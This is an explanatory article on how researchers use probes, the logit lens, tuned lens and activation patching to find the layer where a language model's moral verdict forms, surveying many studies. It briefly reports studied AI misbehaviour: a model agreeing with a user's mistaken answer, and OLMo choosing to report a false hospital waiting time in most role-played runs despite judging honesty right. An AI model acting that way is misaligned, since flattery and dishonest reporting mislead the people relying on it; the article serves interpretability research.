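# At which layer a language model's moral verdict becomes readable, and how the logit lens and tuned lens affect the answer

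## How a language model arrives at a moral verdict, layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Almost all are transformers, which represent the text as a set of vectors and adjust those vectors in a stack of layers (34 in Google's Gemma-3-4B, 64 in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B). The model then turns the output of the last layer into its prediction. If the text asks whether an act is acceptable, the probabilities of words like "justified" and "wrong" amount to a moral verdict. Researchers have tried to find the layer at which that verdict first becomes readable. Some train a classifier on the vectors of a middle layer. Others use the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final prediction step directly to a middle layer's vectors, or the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction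 to the vectors before that step. The layer they report depends partly on the method.

Anyone who wants to monitor or change a model's moral judgments from the inside has to choose a layer. The layer where a verdict becomes readable also bears on whether the model computes it from the whole situation or just reacts to words such as "stealing". The latter is a version of the superficial "moral mimicry" that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) set out to test for.

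### From tokens to hidden states

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) includes the example prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The last word is a moral cue, a word that sets up a moral judgment, and the model has to continue from there.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary has 262,144 entries. The splits can be unexpected. For the Llama and Qwen models, "morally" is one token, while "ethically" is two, "eth" and "ically". The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B, and every layer updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state (many papers call it the residual stream). If each of the prompt's eight words is one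 token and a start-of-text marker precedes them, Gemma-3-4B produces 9 × 34 = 306 hidden states across its 34 layers. The hidden states at the last token matter most for the verdict, because the model predicts the next word from that position.

A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

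h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at some position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward block.

Attention heads move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a head does this at the final position. The head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the hidden states at those positions, passes it through a learned matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at the final position. Information about "Stealing" or "dying" can reach "morally" this way. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the hidden state at "Stealing" never contains anything about the dying child, and a verdict on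 the whole act cannot exist anywhere before the word "child".

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The models that Liga and colleagues studied have roughly 8,000 to 19,000 neurons per layer. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view of the block as a memory, in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

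The model also normalises the input to each of these blocks. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. This changes only the copy that enters the block. The running sum keeps its own scale, which matters when decoding a middle layer.

Information passes from one layer to the next only through the hidden states. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for standard transformers. Reading the hidden states makes sense because anything about the stolen medicine that influences the last layer must have passed through the hidden states of the layers before it. But it need not have passed through the final position at every layer. A third of the way up, the decisive information may still be at "Stealing" or "child", to be moved by an attention head in a later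 layer, and a method that examines only the final position will miss it.

### From the last hidden state to a word

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary. (Strictly one column per token, but the answer words in these studies are all single tokens.) The product for a given word is its logit, an unbounded score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

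P(word) = exp(logit(word)) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "justified" is one unit higher than the logit for "wrong", "justified" is about 2.7 times as probable. If it is five units higher, "justified" is about 150 times as probable.

The last hidden state is a sum of outputs from the network's parts, so one can calculate how much each part contributed to a logit if the scaling factor of the final normalisation is held fixed. Liga and colleagues did this for the difference between the logits of positive and negative answer words in 14 models. On prompts ending in "is morally", the feed-forward blocks contributed a median of 73% of the difference and the attention heads 33% (medians over models need not add up to 100%). These figures include only direct contributions. Ten heads selected in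 each model directly contributed only 2.2% of the difference, but replacing their output with its average removed 23% of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair, so most of their influence ran through later components.

### Putting a number on the verdict

An acceptability verdict is the difference between the scores a model gives to a positive and a negative answer word about an act, such as "acceptable" and "wrong". Following the verdict through the layers requires a single number, the verdict gap, which the two main studies of moral verdicts compute differently.

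Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), use two answer words. Their prompts describe events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, 100 in all, and each event comes in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract telling of 400 to 900 characters. The verdict gap on one prompt is

logit(Yes) − logit(No)

at the final position. A positive number means that the model leans towards "Yes". Geometrically this is very simple. Subtract the unembedding column for "No" from the one for "Yes", and the result is a direction in the space of hidden states; the verdict gap measures how far the normalised hidden state points along it.

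Liga and colleagues use a larger set of words. They add up the probabilities of 14 positive words (acceptable, justified, right, permissible, okay, correct, good, fine, moral, ethical, appropriate, proper, great and sensible) and subtract the summed probabilities of 14 negative ones (unacceptable, unjust, wrong, forbidden, terrible, incorrect, bad, poor, immoral, unethical, inappropriate, improper, awful and foolish). This gives each prompt a score S between −1 and 1. Probability that a model assigns to "okay" rather than "acceptable" still counts fully towards the score, because both words are on the positive list.

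Both teams then compare prompts, because a score on a single prompt mixes the model's reaction to the act with its general tendencies. Instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, for example, favours "No" by about 8 logits on average even when the event is described abstractly. Subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels a constant bias like this. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz define the paired verdict gap as the sympathetic score minus the condemning score for the same event. Liga and colleagues use S for the better version of an act minus S for the worse version.

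The versions themselves are quite unlike each other in the two studies. A sympathetic and a condemning telling can differ in nearly every sentence, and in who narrates. Liga and colleagues use minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in a few words and call for opposite verdicts:

- "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally"
- "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally"

In the researchers' main set, the two versions of each prompt have the same number of tokens and differ in one to three of them, so every position in one version has a counterpart in the other. Five annotators, who did not know what the researchers intended with each pair, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept 227, of which 80 were moral. The rest concerned prudence, manners, taste, evidence, or things that involve no judgment of conduct.

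A minimal pair holds the grammar and setting constant, but the verdict may still be only a reaction to vocabulary, since a word like "mocking" is unpleasant wherever it appears. Liga and colleagues therefore also wrote 73 pairs whose versions differ only in a neutral word, such as "with" and "without". *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) crosses two properties of a moral text, its style of reasoning and whether its judgment is favourable, so that neither predicts the other. In three instruction-tuned models, the two properties lay along separate directions in the hidden states. This is decent evidence that the favourable-or-unfavourable signal is not just a by-product of reasoning style, but it does not rule out that the signal reflects the emotional charge of individual words.

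The choice between logits and probabilities can change the shape of a curve over layers. Suppose the positive words together have a probability of 0.40 and the negative words 0.20, so S is 0.20. If the model instead spreads most of its probability over unrelated words, leaving 0.02 and 0.01, S drops to 0.01, although the positive words are still twice as probable as the negative ones. A difference of logits is not affected by the unrelated words. Short prompts can leave little probability for evaluative words. When Llama-3.2-1B received a phrase ending in plain "is", without "morally", these words got only 2 to 16% of the probability. Liga and colleagues raised this to 31 to 63% by placing two sentences in front, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad. Where they could not do so, they switched to the logarithm of the ratio of the positive total to the negative total,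 which is 0.69 in both examples above.

### Depth, and two kinds of model

Researchers compare layers across models by depth, which is the layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 25 is late in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, at a depth of 0.74, but early in the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, at 0.39. Papers differ in whether they number layers from zero and whether they record the hidden state before or after a layer. These differences can shift a layer's number by one, which changes the depth by 0.03 in a 34-layer model, so the second decimal of a reported depth is not very reliable.

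Models also differ in their training. A base model (or pretrained model) has learned only to continue text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further, usually on example answers and then on feedback about which answers are better, until it responds to requests like a chatbot. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, which share their architecture, tokenizer and original training, so any difference must come from the further training. Liga and colleagues study seven such pairs, from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

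Instruction-tuned models normally receive input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks each speaker's turn. Liga and colleagues leave it out and give both kinds of model the same raw text. This makes the comparison fair, but their results therefore describe how a chat model completes a sentence. The format can matter a good deal. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how often models choose an action that they have judged to be wrong. In scenarios with nothing at stake, dropping the chat template reversed the sign of that discrepancy in models trained with two recipes from the research institute Ai2, but not in Meta's models. A layer found on raw text may therefore not carry over unchanged to a conversation.

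### One forward pass

Each layer measurement covers a single forward pass, one trip through the model's layers that ends in a one-word answer. Liga and colleagues say they did not measure free-form judgments or explanations. The measurements also cover only open-weight models, because researchers need access to the hidden states, and the models in these two studies have at most 32 billion parameters.

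When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and all the layers run again. The verdict can take shape over hundreds of these passes, so naming a layer at best partly locates it. Such reasoning can also change the answer. Reblitz-Richardson collected some answers from the first generated token and others after free-text reasoning. In one scenario, a hospital employee can protect her job by reporting a false waiting time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged honest reporting to be right when it reasoned first and was asked about her in the third person, but it chose the false figure in 20 of 32 runs when it was placed in her role and told to reply with a single letter. The two conditions differ in viewpoint as well as in reasoning, so this case alone cannot show which difference changed the answer. A separate experiment kept the viewpoint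 fixed and had the model write about the stakes before acting, with an equally long non-moral writing task as the control. In both models that showed a discrepancy between judgment and choice, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writing about the stakes moved the choice back towards the model's own judgment.

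## Four meanings of "the layer where the verdict forms"

Suppose a researcher reports that Gemma-3-4B forms its verdict on "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" at layer 20 of 34. (The number is invented.) That could mean any of four things:

1. The moral topic is readable at layer 20. A classifier can use the hidden state to tell prompts about moral matters from prompts about, say, the weather.
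2. Acceptability is readable. A trained classifier can tell acts that people accept from acts that people condemn.
3. The answer word is readable. Applying the model's own final prediction step to layer 20 already puts "justified" and "wrong" in the order they will have in the answer.
4. The answer is fixed. Copying the hidden state from layer 20 into a run on a different act carries the answer over with it.

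A model can satisfy any one of these at a layer where it fails another.

The moral topic is the easiest to find. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, calls detecting it a "low bar", and a moral cue can be enough. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, they found 91 features that separated moral from neutral prompts, with a mean activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When they swapped the last words, the activation was 0.096 on neutral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.007 on moral prompts ending in "typically". A detector built on such features would flag "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as a moral matter. It would reveal little about any verdict, because the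 14 autoencoders captured a median of only 4% of the difference between the better and the worse version of a pair. This is a limit of the autoencoders, and another classifier might still find the verdict in the same layers.

The usual classifier for acceptability is a linear probe. It computes w·h + b from the hidden state h and classifies the act as acceptable if the result is positive. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, so the probe can use any direction in the space of hidden states. The model's answer depends on one direction, the difference between the unembedding columns of the answer words. In a simplified example without normalisation, hidden states have two entries. Acceptable acts produce (1, 0), wrong acts produce (−1, 0), and the answer direction is (0, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classifies every act correctly, while the verdict gap is 0 for all of them.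 If a later layer adds three times the first entry to the second, the states become (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the gap becomes 3 for acceptable acts and −3 for wrong ones. Acceptability is therefore readable at an earlier layer than the answer word.

An answer word can also be readable before the act has influenced it. "Wrong" often follows "morally", so an early layer might favour it after any prompt with this ending. The reading for "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" would then agree with the final answer, but it would be the same if "Mocking" were replaced with "Comforting". Copying the hidden state at that layer from one run into the other would change nothing. The paired verdict gap would be 0 there, which exposes the problem.

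A reading can change even after it is first correct. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the logit lens to questions whose answer was in one of several documents. When that document was in the middle of a long input, the correct word first became the top prediction at about the usual layer, but many more layers passed before it stayed there. Kongmanee did not intervene on the hidden states, so this shows only that an early reading can change in later layers.

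### Activation patching

To find out whether the answer is fixed at some layer, researchers change the hidden state there and see what happens to the answer. The standard method is activation patching. It needs two prompts, often called clean and corrupt. Here the clean prompt could be "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the corrupt prompt the version with "Mocking". The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the hidden state at the final position after layer L. Then the researcher runs the corrupt prompt, swaps in the saved vector at the same position and layer, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and records the verdict gap (positive minus negative answer words on this one prompt). The result is usually expressed as a recovery:

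recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the gap is 2.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupt run and 0.5 in the patched run, the recovery is 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5.

Both ends of the curve are known in advance, so the only open question is where it climbs. Before the first layer, the vector at the final position represents only the word "morally", which the two prompts share, so the recovery is 0. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from this vector alone, so the recovery is 1. A recovery near 1 at a middle layer is quite a strong result, because the answer comes out as if the act were "Comforting" even though the later layers can still copy information about "Mocking" from the earlier positions.

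High recovery at layer L means that the decisive information arrived at layer L or earlier, because the hidden state is a running sum and copying it also copies what every earlier layer contributed. To isolate what one layer adds, researchers copy the output of a single component instead. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which investigates why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, replaces the whole hidden state after a layer in some runs and only the output of that layer's attention in others. Liga and colleagues point out that the effects of single components don't necessarily add up to their combined effect, because each patch leaves the other components in place.

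Raw patching effects can also be misleading. When Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with control pairs about topics such as the weather in Paris, 442 of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. Hardly any of this difference was specific to particular heads, since nearly every effect was larger on the moral pairs. The recovery formula removes such differences in overall size by dividing by the gap between the two prompts' verdict scores. The result is unstable when that gap is tiny, so such pairs are best left out.

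### From "readable" to "formed"

Many statements about where a model forms something rest on a readout, meaning any method that turns a hidden state into a label or a word, without an intervention. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. At layer L a readout recovers the verdict, and at earlier layers it does not.
2. It succeeds at layer L because the hidden state there contains the verdict.
3. It fails earlier because the hidden state does not contain the verdict yet.
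4. The layers after L produce the answer from what the readout recovers.
5. So the model forms the verdict at layer L.

Only the opening line is a measurement. Everything between it and the conclusion is an assumption, and each assumption has known counterexamples.

A probe's success may not come from the hidden state, because the probe is itself a trained model and may have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. The study trained probes to label parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. It also trained them on a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and keeps that tag in every sentence. These labels follow no grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on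 the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

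Moral probes have the same problem, because many moral words are loaded. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a classifier that uses only the words in a sentence, without a language model. It reached 86% on pairs of one moral and one neutral sentence ("She betrayed the woman", "She greeted the woman"). It reached 63% on pairs where the context decides whether an act is good or bad, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. A probe that scores 86% on the first kind of pair therefore does no better than a classifier that sees only the words.

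Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, dispute the distinction behind control tasks. They argue that there is no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate. They also prove that hidden states cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence itself does.

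This proof complicates the search for a layer. The vectors that enter the first layer already encode the whole prompt, so a sufficiently powerful classifier with access to all of them could compute the verdict at depth 0. "Acceptability is readable" identifies a particular layer only if we restrict the classifier, for instance to linear probes at the final position. The result is then about how easy the verdict is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring this ease directly, with a score that combines a probe's accuracy and complexity.

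Control tasks also have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that seemed highly selective by other measures scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. The paper concludes that success on random labels need not be due to the probe alone. That seems right, since the labels depend on the word's identity, which the hidden state also contains. Researchers still use control tasks in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because position was the likely shortcut there. For moral prompts the likely shortcut is the verb, so a good control would give each verb a random verdict.

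Even if the probe passes all of this, the verdict may already have been present at earlier layers where the probe failed. The information could be at another position, or at the final position in a form that the readout cannot decode. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case outside morality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given multiple-choice science questions that it could answer, along with a user's mistaken opinion ("I believe the answer is (B)"), and it then agreed with the user. With the logit lens, all four answer letters stayed near chance until layer 16, and the user's letter became more probable than the others from layer 17. But patching the final position with the hidden state from a run without the opinion began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. The opinion was therefore affecting the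 answer for about five of the model's 32 layers before the logit lens showed it.

The opinion may be only an input to the answer, and the answer itself may form at layer 17, as the lens suggests. Chen and colleagues also swapped the labels of two options without stating any opinion, and in that case patching had almost no effect before layer 17. So the lens gave the correct layer for the choice of a letter but did not show the information that would bias it. Both matter to anyone who wants to know when a model's moral verdict becomes hard to change.

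Another assumption is that later layers use what the readout recovers. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) tested this on dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B had to infer how expert its partner was. Of the layers sampled, linear probes did best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against a chance level of 25%. Patching the difference between two levels of expertise into that layer produced a recovery of only 0.01. Recovery was 0.86 at layer 36, although the probes had fallen almost to chance by layer 40. Recovery here is based on the confidence of a classifier at the end of the network, not on the model's words. However, late patches also replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. The study covers one model and 28 dialogues.

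Within a single layer, a probe and the model can also rely on different features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed the direction of a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features found only in the probe's group changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers selected features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The features found only in the probe's group therefore do affect the model's answers, but less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

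Models may not always encode information before using it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports the opposite order for comparing quantities. Intervening at layer 5 shifted the answers by a modest 2.8 percentage points, while intervening at the late layers had no measurable effect, even though their geometric structure was clearer. However, the intervention moved the hidden state along only one straight direction, and the paper acknowledges that late layers may use magnitude in a more complex way.

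A probe may also be highly accurate at a layer only because information written much earlier is still readable there. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives this as a reason not to choose the layer with the most accurate probe. In the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a probe informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but intervening had the largest effect at layer 5. The probe was perfectly accurate at layer 5 too, but its accuracy curve alone would not have identified that layer.

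Amnesic probing turns a probe into a causal test. Researchers delete the direction w that the probe uses, replacing h with h − (h·w / |w|²) w, and check whether the model's answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that an unchanged answer does not prove the information is unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. The survey recommends probes for establishing that information is present and for generating hypotheses. It rejects two common inferences: that high probe accuracy shows the model uses the information, and that low accuracy shows the information is absent.

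### Turning a curve into a layer

Patching does not by itself produce a layer either. Like probing and the lenses, it produces a curve, and an onset rule converts the curve into a single number. Here is an invented verdict gap for one prompt in a model with 12 layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

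The gap's final value is 3.0. It first reaches a tenth of that value at layer 6 (depth 0.50) and half at layer 9 (depth 0.75). It falls below half again at layer 10, then stays above half from layer 11 (depth 0.92) onward. Reaching a tenth, first reaching half, and staying above half are all reasonable definitions of onset, but for the same verdict they give layers ranging from the middle of the network to nearly its end.

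Published rules differ about as much. Reblitz-Richardson takes the first layer at which a probe reaches 60% accuracy. With two classes, guessing gives 50%, so this threshold is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. Liga and colleagues take the first layer at which patching recovers half of the verdict gap. Even if the two curves had the same shape, the 60% rule would tend to return an earlier layer. The choice of rule matters less when a curve is steep. In the label-swapping experiment by Chen and colleagues, recovery was near zero before layer 17 and jumped at that layer, so most thresholds would give the same answer.

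Low thresholds also let in noise. A common safeguard is to require several consecutive layers above the threshold, but neighbouring layers share most of their content, so a chance fluctuation at one is likely to recur at the next. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 65 stages with a weak signal that began at stage 20. When the noise at neighbouring stages was strongly correlated, requiring three consecutive stages put the onset at stage 1, while requiring five gave the correct answer. Both rules were correct when the signal was strong. They then shuffled the labels for a real protein-structure prediction model, so that any onset detected would be false. The three-stage rule still detected one in 12 to 17% of cases and the five-stage rule in 4 to 7%, against an intended 5%.

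With the correct labels, their probe was above the threshold at all 48 layers of the protein model, so the onset was the first layer and was uninformative. Probes for moral content can have the same problem, since Reblitz-Richardson reports that moral content is readable from the earliest layer of OLMo-2. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had a second rule for such cases, which picks the first layer to reach 90% of the total gain over the starting value. On the invented curve above, that is layer 12, at a depth of 1.00.

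## How early trained probes find moral content and acceptability

Published studies find moral information readable at depths from the first layer to nearly the last, although researchers often place it in the middle of the network. Yu and colleagues, for instance, summarize earlier work as finding moral foundations readable "particularly in mid-layers". Much of the spread comes from which label researchers train the probe to predict and which positions in the text supply the hidden states.

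### Moral against neutral text

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 16 layers, to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The 240 sentence pairs cover six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which traces people's moral judgments to a few concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each category had its own probe at every layer. The probes for authority made no errors at any layer. The lowest accuracy of any probe was 87.5%, for care at the second layer.

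These figures are rough because each test set had at most 16 sentences. A score of 87.5% means two errors, and a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences.

As a control, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes of the same design on six non-moral contrasts, including tense, grammatical number and topic, and every one of them also reached 100% accuracy at some layer. A linear probe can apparently pick up almost any consistent difference between short paired sentences, moral or not.

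Reblitz-Richardson also made the probes' task easier by averaging the hidden states over all tokens of the sentence at each layer. In "She betrayed the woman", the word "betrayed" is enough to reveal the answer, and after a single layer its hidden state probably still resembles the vector that the model looked up for it. Because that word contributes about a quarter of the average, the probe can succeed before the model has done much computation.

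When accuracy is this flat, it cannot show where the moral signal is strongest. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much each probe tolerated before its accuracy fell below 60%. In an early training checkpoint, probes on the late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as probes on the early layers. Most of that gap seems to reflect the size of the hidden states rather than a moral signal that strengthens with depth, because the hidden states grow about eightfold over the same layers and a fixed amount of noise is relatively smaller in the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the hidden states, the ratio fell to about two, and even the remaining difference may be an artefact.

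Finer distinctions of topic seem to need more layers. Liga and colleagues separated moral matters from other norms, such as manners or prudence, using a method related to the logit lens instead of a trained probe. The separation was best at depths of 0.6 to 0.9.

### Moral foundations and ethical frameworks

Yu and colleagues looked for individual moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they averaged the last token's hidden state across about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios that only breach a social convention. This gave them one direction per foundation and layer without training a classifier. For four of the models, they also measured how closely these directions align with the features of sparse autoencoders.

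In the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the alignment peaked around layers 15 to 19 of 32, a relative depth of 0.47 to 0.59. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was high in the early and late layers and lower in between. In Qwen3-30B, it peaked in the last layers.

The Llama peak provides little evidence about when a foundation becomes readable, although people often have this kind of result in mind when they speak of middle layers. The measure compares two sets of directions, so it also depends on the quality of the autoencoder at each layer. The researchers sampled only every fourth layer, so "15 to 19" refers to two neighbouring samples.

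Their test on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation is more direct. In the base models, the gap between the moral posts and the social-convention baseline was a modest 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored below the baseline at 33% of the layers, compared with 4% after instruction tuning.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. To measure which ethical theories appeared in each step, another language model divided 100 points among five theories, for example 40 for duty-based ethics and 30 for utilitarianism. They trained a probe to predict this mix from the hidden state at the step's last token. They measured its error as KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted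 and actual mixes match. A baseline that always predicts the average mix for the step had an error of 0.159 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen.

The best layer for Llama was 63 of 81 (depth 0.78), with an error of 0.123. For Qwen it was layer 17 of 81 (depth 0.21), with an error of 0.137. Taken at face value, these results mean that the same information is most readable near Llama's output and near Qwen's input.

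The full curves don't support such a sharp contrast. In Llama, 26 layers came within 0.005 of the best score, and layer 50 missed it by only 0.0007. In Qwen, 14 layers came within 0.005. Little is known about Qwen's late layers, because 23 of the probes from layer 57 onward failed to train properly, with errors as high as 11.77. Early layers also did well. Layer 1 of Qwen had an error of 0.148, which gave it about 60% of the best layer's improvement over the baseline.

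Early layers might suffice here because, by the last token of a step, the model has already written out the considerations that determine the label. A probe may need little more than a trace of words like "duty" or "consequences".

### Acceptable against unacceptable acts

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the final token position in every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe predicts the correct answer to questions from one part of ETHICS, a benchmark of short labelled scenarios, so none of them identifies an ethical framework, despite the paper's title. The commonsense part comes closest to an acceptability verdict, since its prompts include the question "Is this morally acceptable?" Questions in other parts are about, for example, whether a scenario is just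 or whether a behaviour reflects a certain trait.

In the base version of Gemma-3-4B, the probes for commonsense, justice and deontology (duties and excuses) did best near layers 20 to 22 of 34, a depth of 0.59 to 0.65, and slightly worse after that. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on commonsense questions rose steadily through the layers, while the deontology probe peaked at layer 30 of 80, a depth of 0.38. In the two largest models, accuracy generally improved until about layer 60 of 80.

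Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on the other parts of the benchmark. They report that this transfer peaks at a depth of about 0.65 in every model, and suggest that the peak is an intrinsic property of transformers. But their transfer charts for the individual models show only four depths (0.01, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.94), so the true peak could lie almost anywhere between 0.25 and 0.94. They also place the peak for Gemma-3-4B at layer 16, a depth of 0.47.

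Transfer was weak even at 0.65. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe scored 67% on virtue questions, and the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice questions, about as good as guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have no single good-or-bad dimension. That may be true, but each part of the benchmark has its own question and layout, and a probe can fail on a new layout even if the moral information is the same.

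The probes' predictions are somewhat related to the model's behaviour. When the deontology and utilitarianism probes gave confident but conflicting predictions for a scenario, the model's answers varied more between samples, with correlations of about 0.3 in three models. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so hard scenarios could have caused both the conflicting predictions and the variation.

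Reblitz-Richardson's harder dataset also tests acceptability, which here depends on context. The sentences in each of its 200 pairs differ in only a word or two. For example, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, or a judge takes a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. On the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe was most accurate at layer 7 of 16, where it reached 85.8%. At checkpoints from early in training, the best layers were 8 to 10. A probe could tell the moral and neutral sentences apart at the first layer of the same model, with the same averaging over tokens, so the difference in depth must come from the sentences and their labels.

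### The vocabulary objection

The main objection to early onsets is that the probe detects moral vocabulary before the model has computed a verdict. This is hard to dispute when the task is to separate moral from neutral sentences, because a classifier that uses only word counts reaches 86%. Averaging over tokens at the first layer gives a probe much the same information in a richer form.

The sentences whose moral label depends on context are a better test. The 200 pairs come in four types, according to whether the label depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. To make the test stricter, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no decisive words with them. The probe's accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for the word-count classifier.

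The role pairs are the most informative because word counts help least with them (57%). The probe reached 81% on these pairs without training on any of them. In a freshly initialised network, transfer across the four types was at chance, so the probe's success depends on something the model learned from text and not only on the large number of dimensions.

The probe could still have learned only how words relate to each other. A word-count classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, while a trained model probably gives them similar vectors. A probe trained on three types of pair could therefore learn that pleasant words go with acceptable acts, which would help it on the fourth. This makes a classifier trained on averaged word vectors a harder baseline to beat than word counts. However, accuracy peaks at layers 7 to 10, which counts against this explanation, because there would be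 little reason for a peak there if only word vectors mattered.

The order in which the probes became accurate during training weakly supports the same conclusion. Averaged over layers, the probe for moral against neutral sentences passed 70% after 1,000 training steps, while the probe for the context pairs took about 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading much into this order because, across four datasets, the ones that were easiest to separate by word counts also became readable first.

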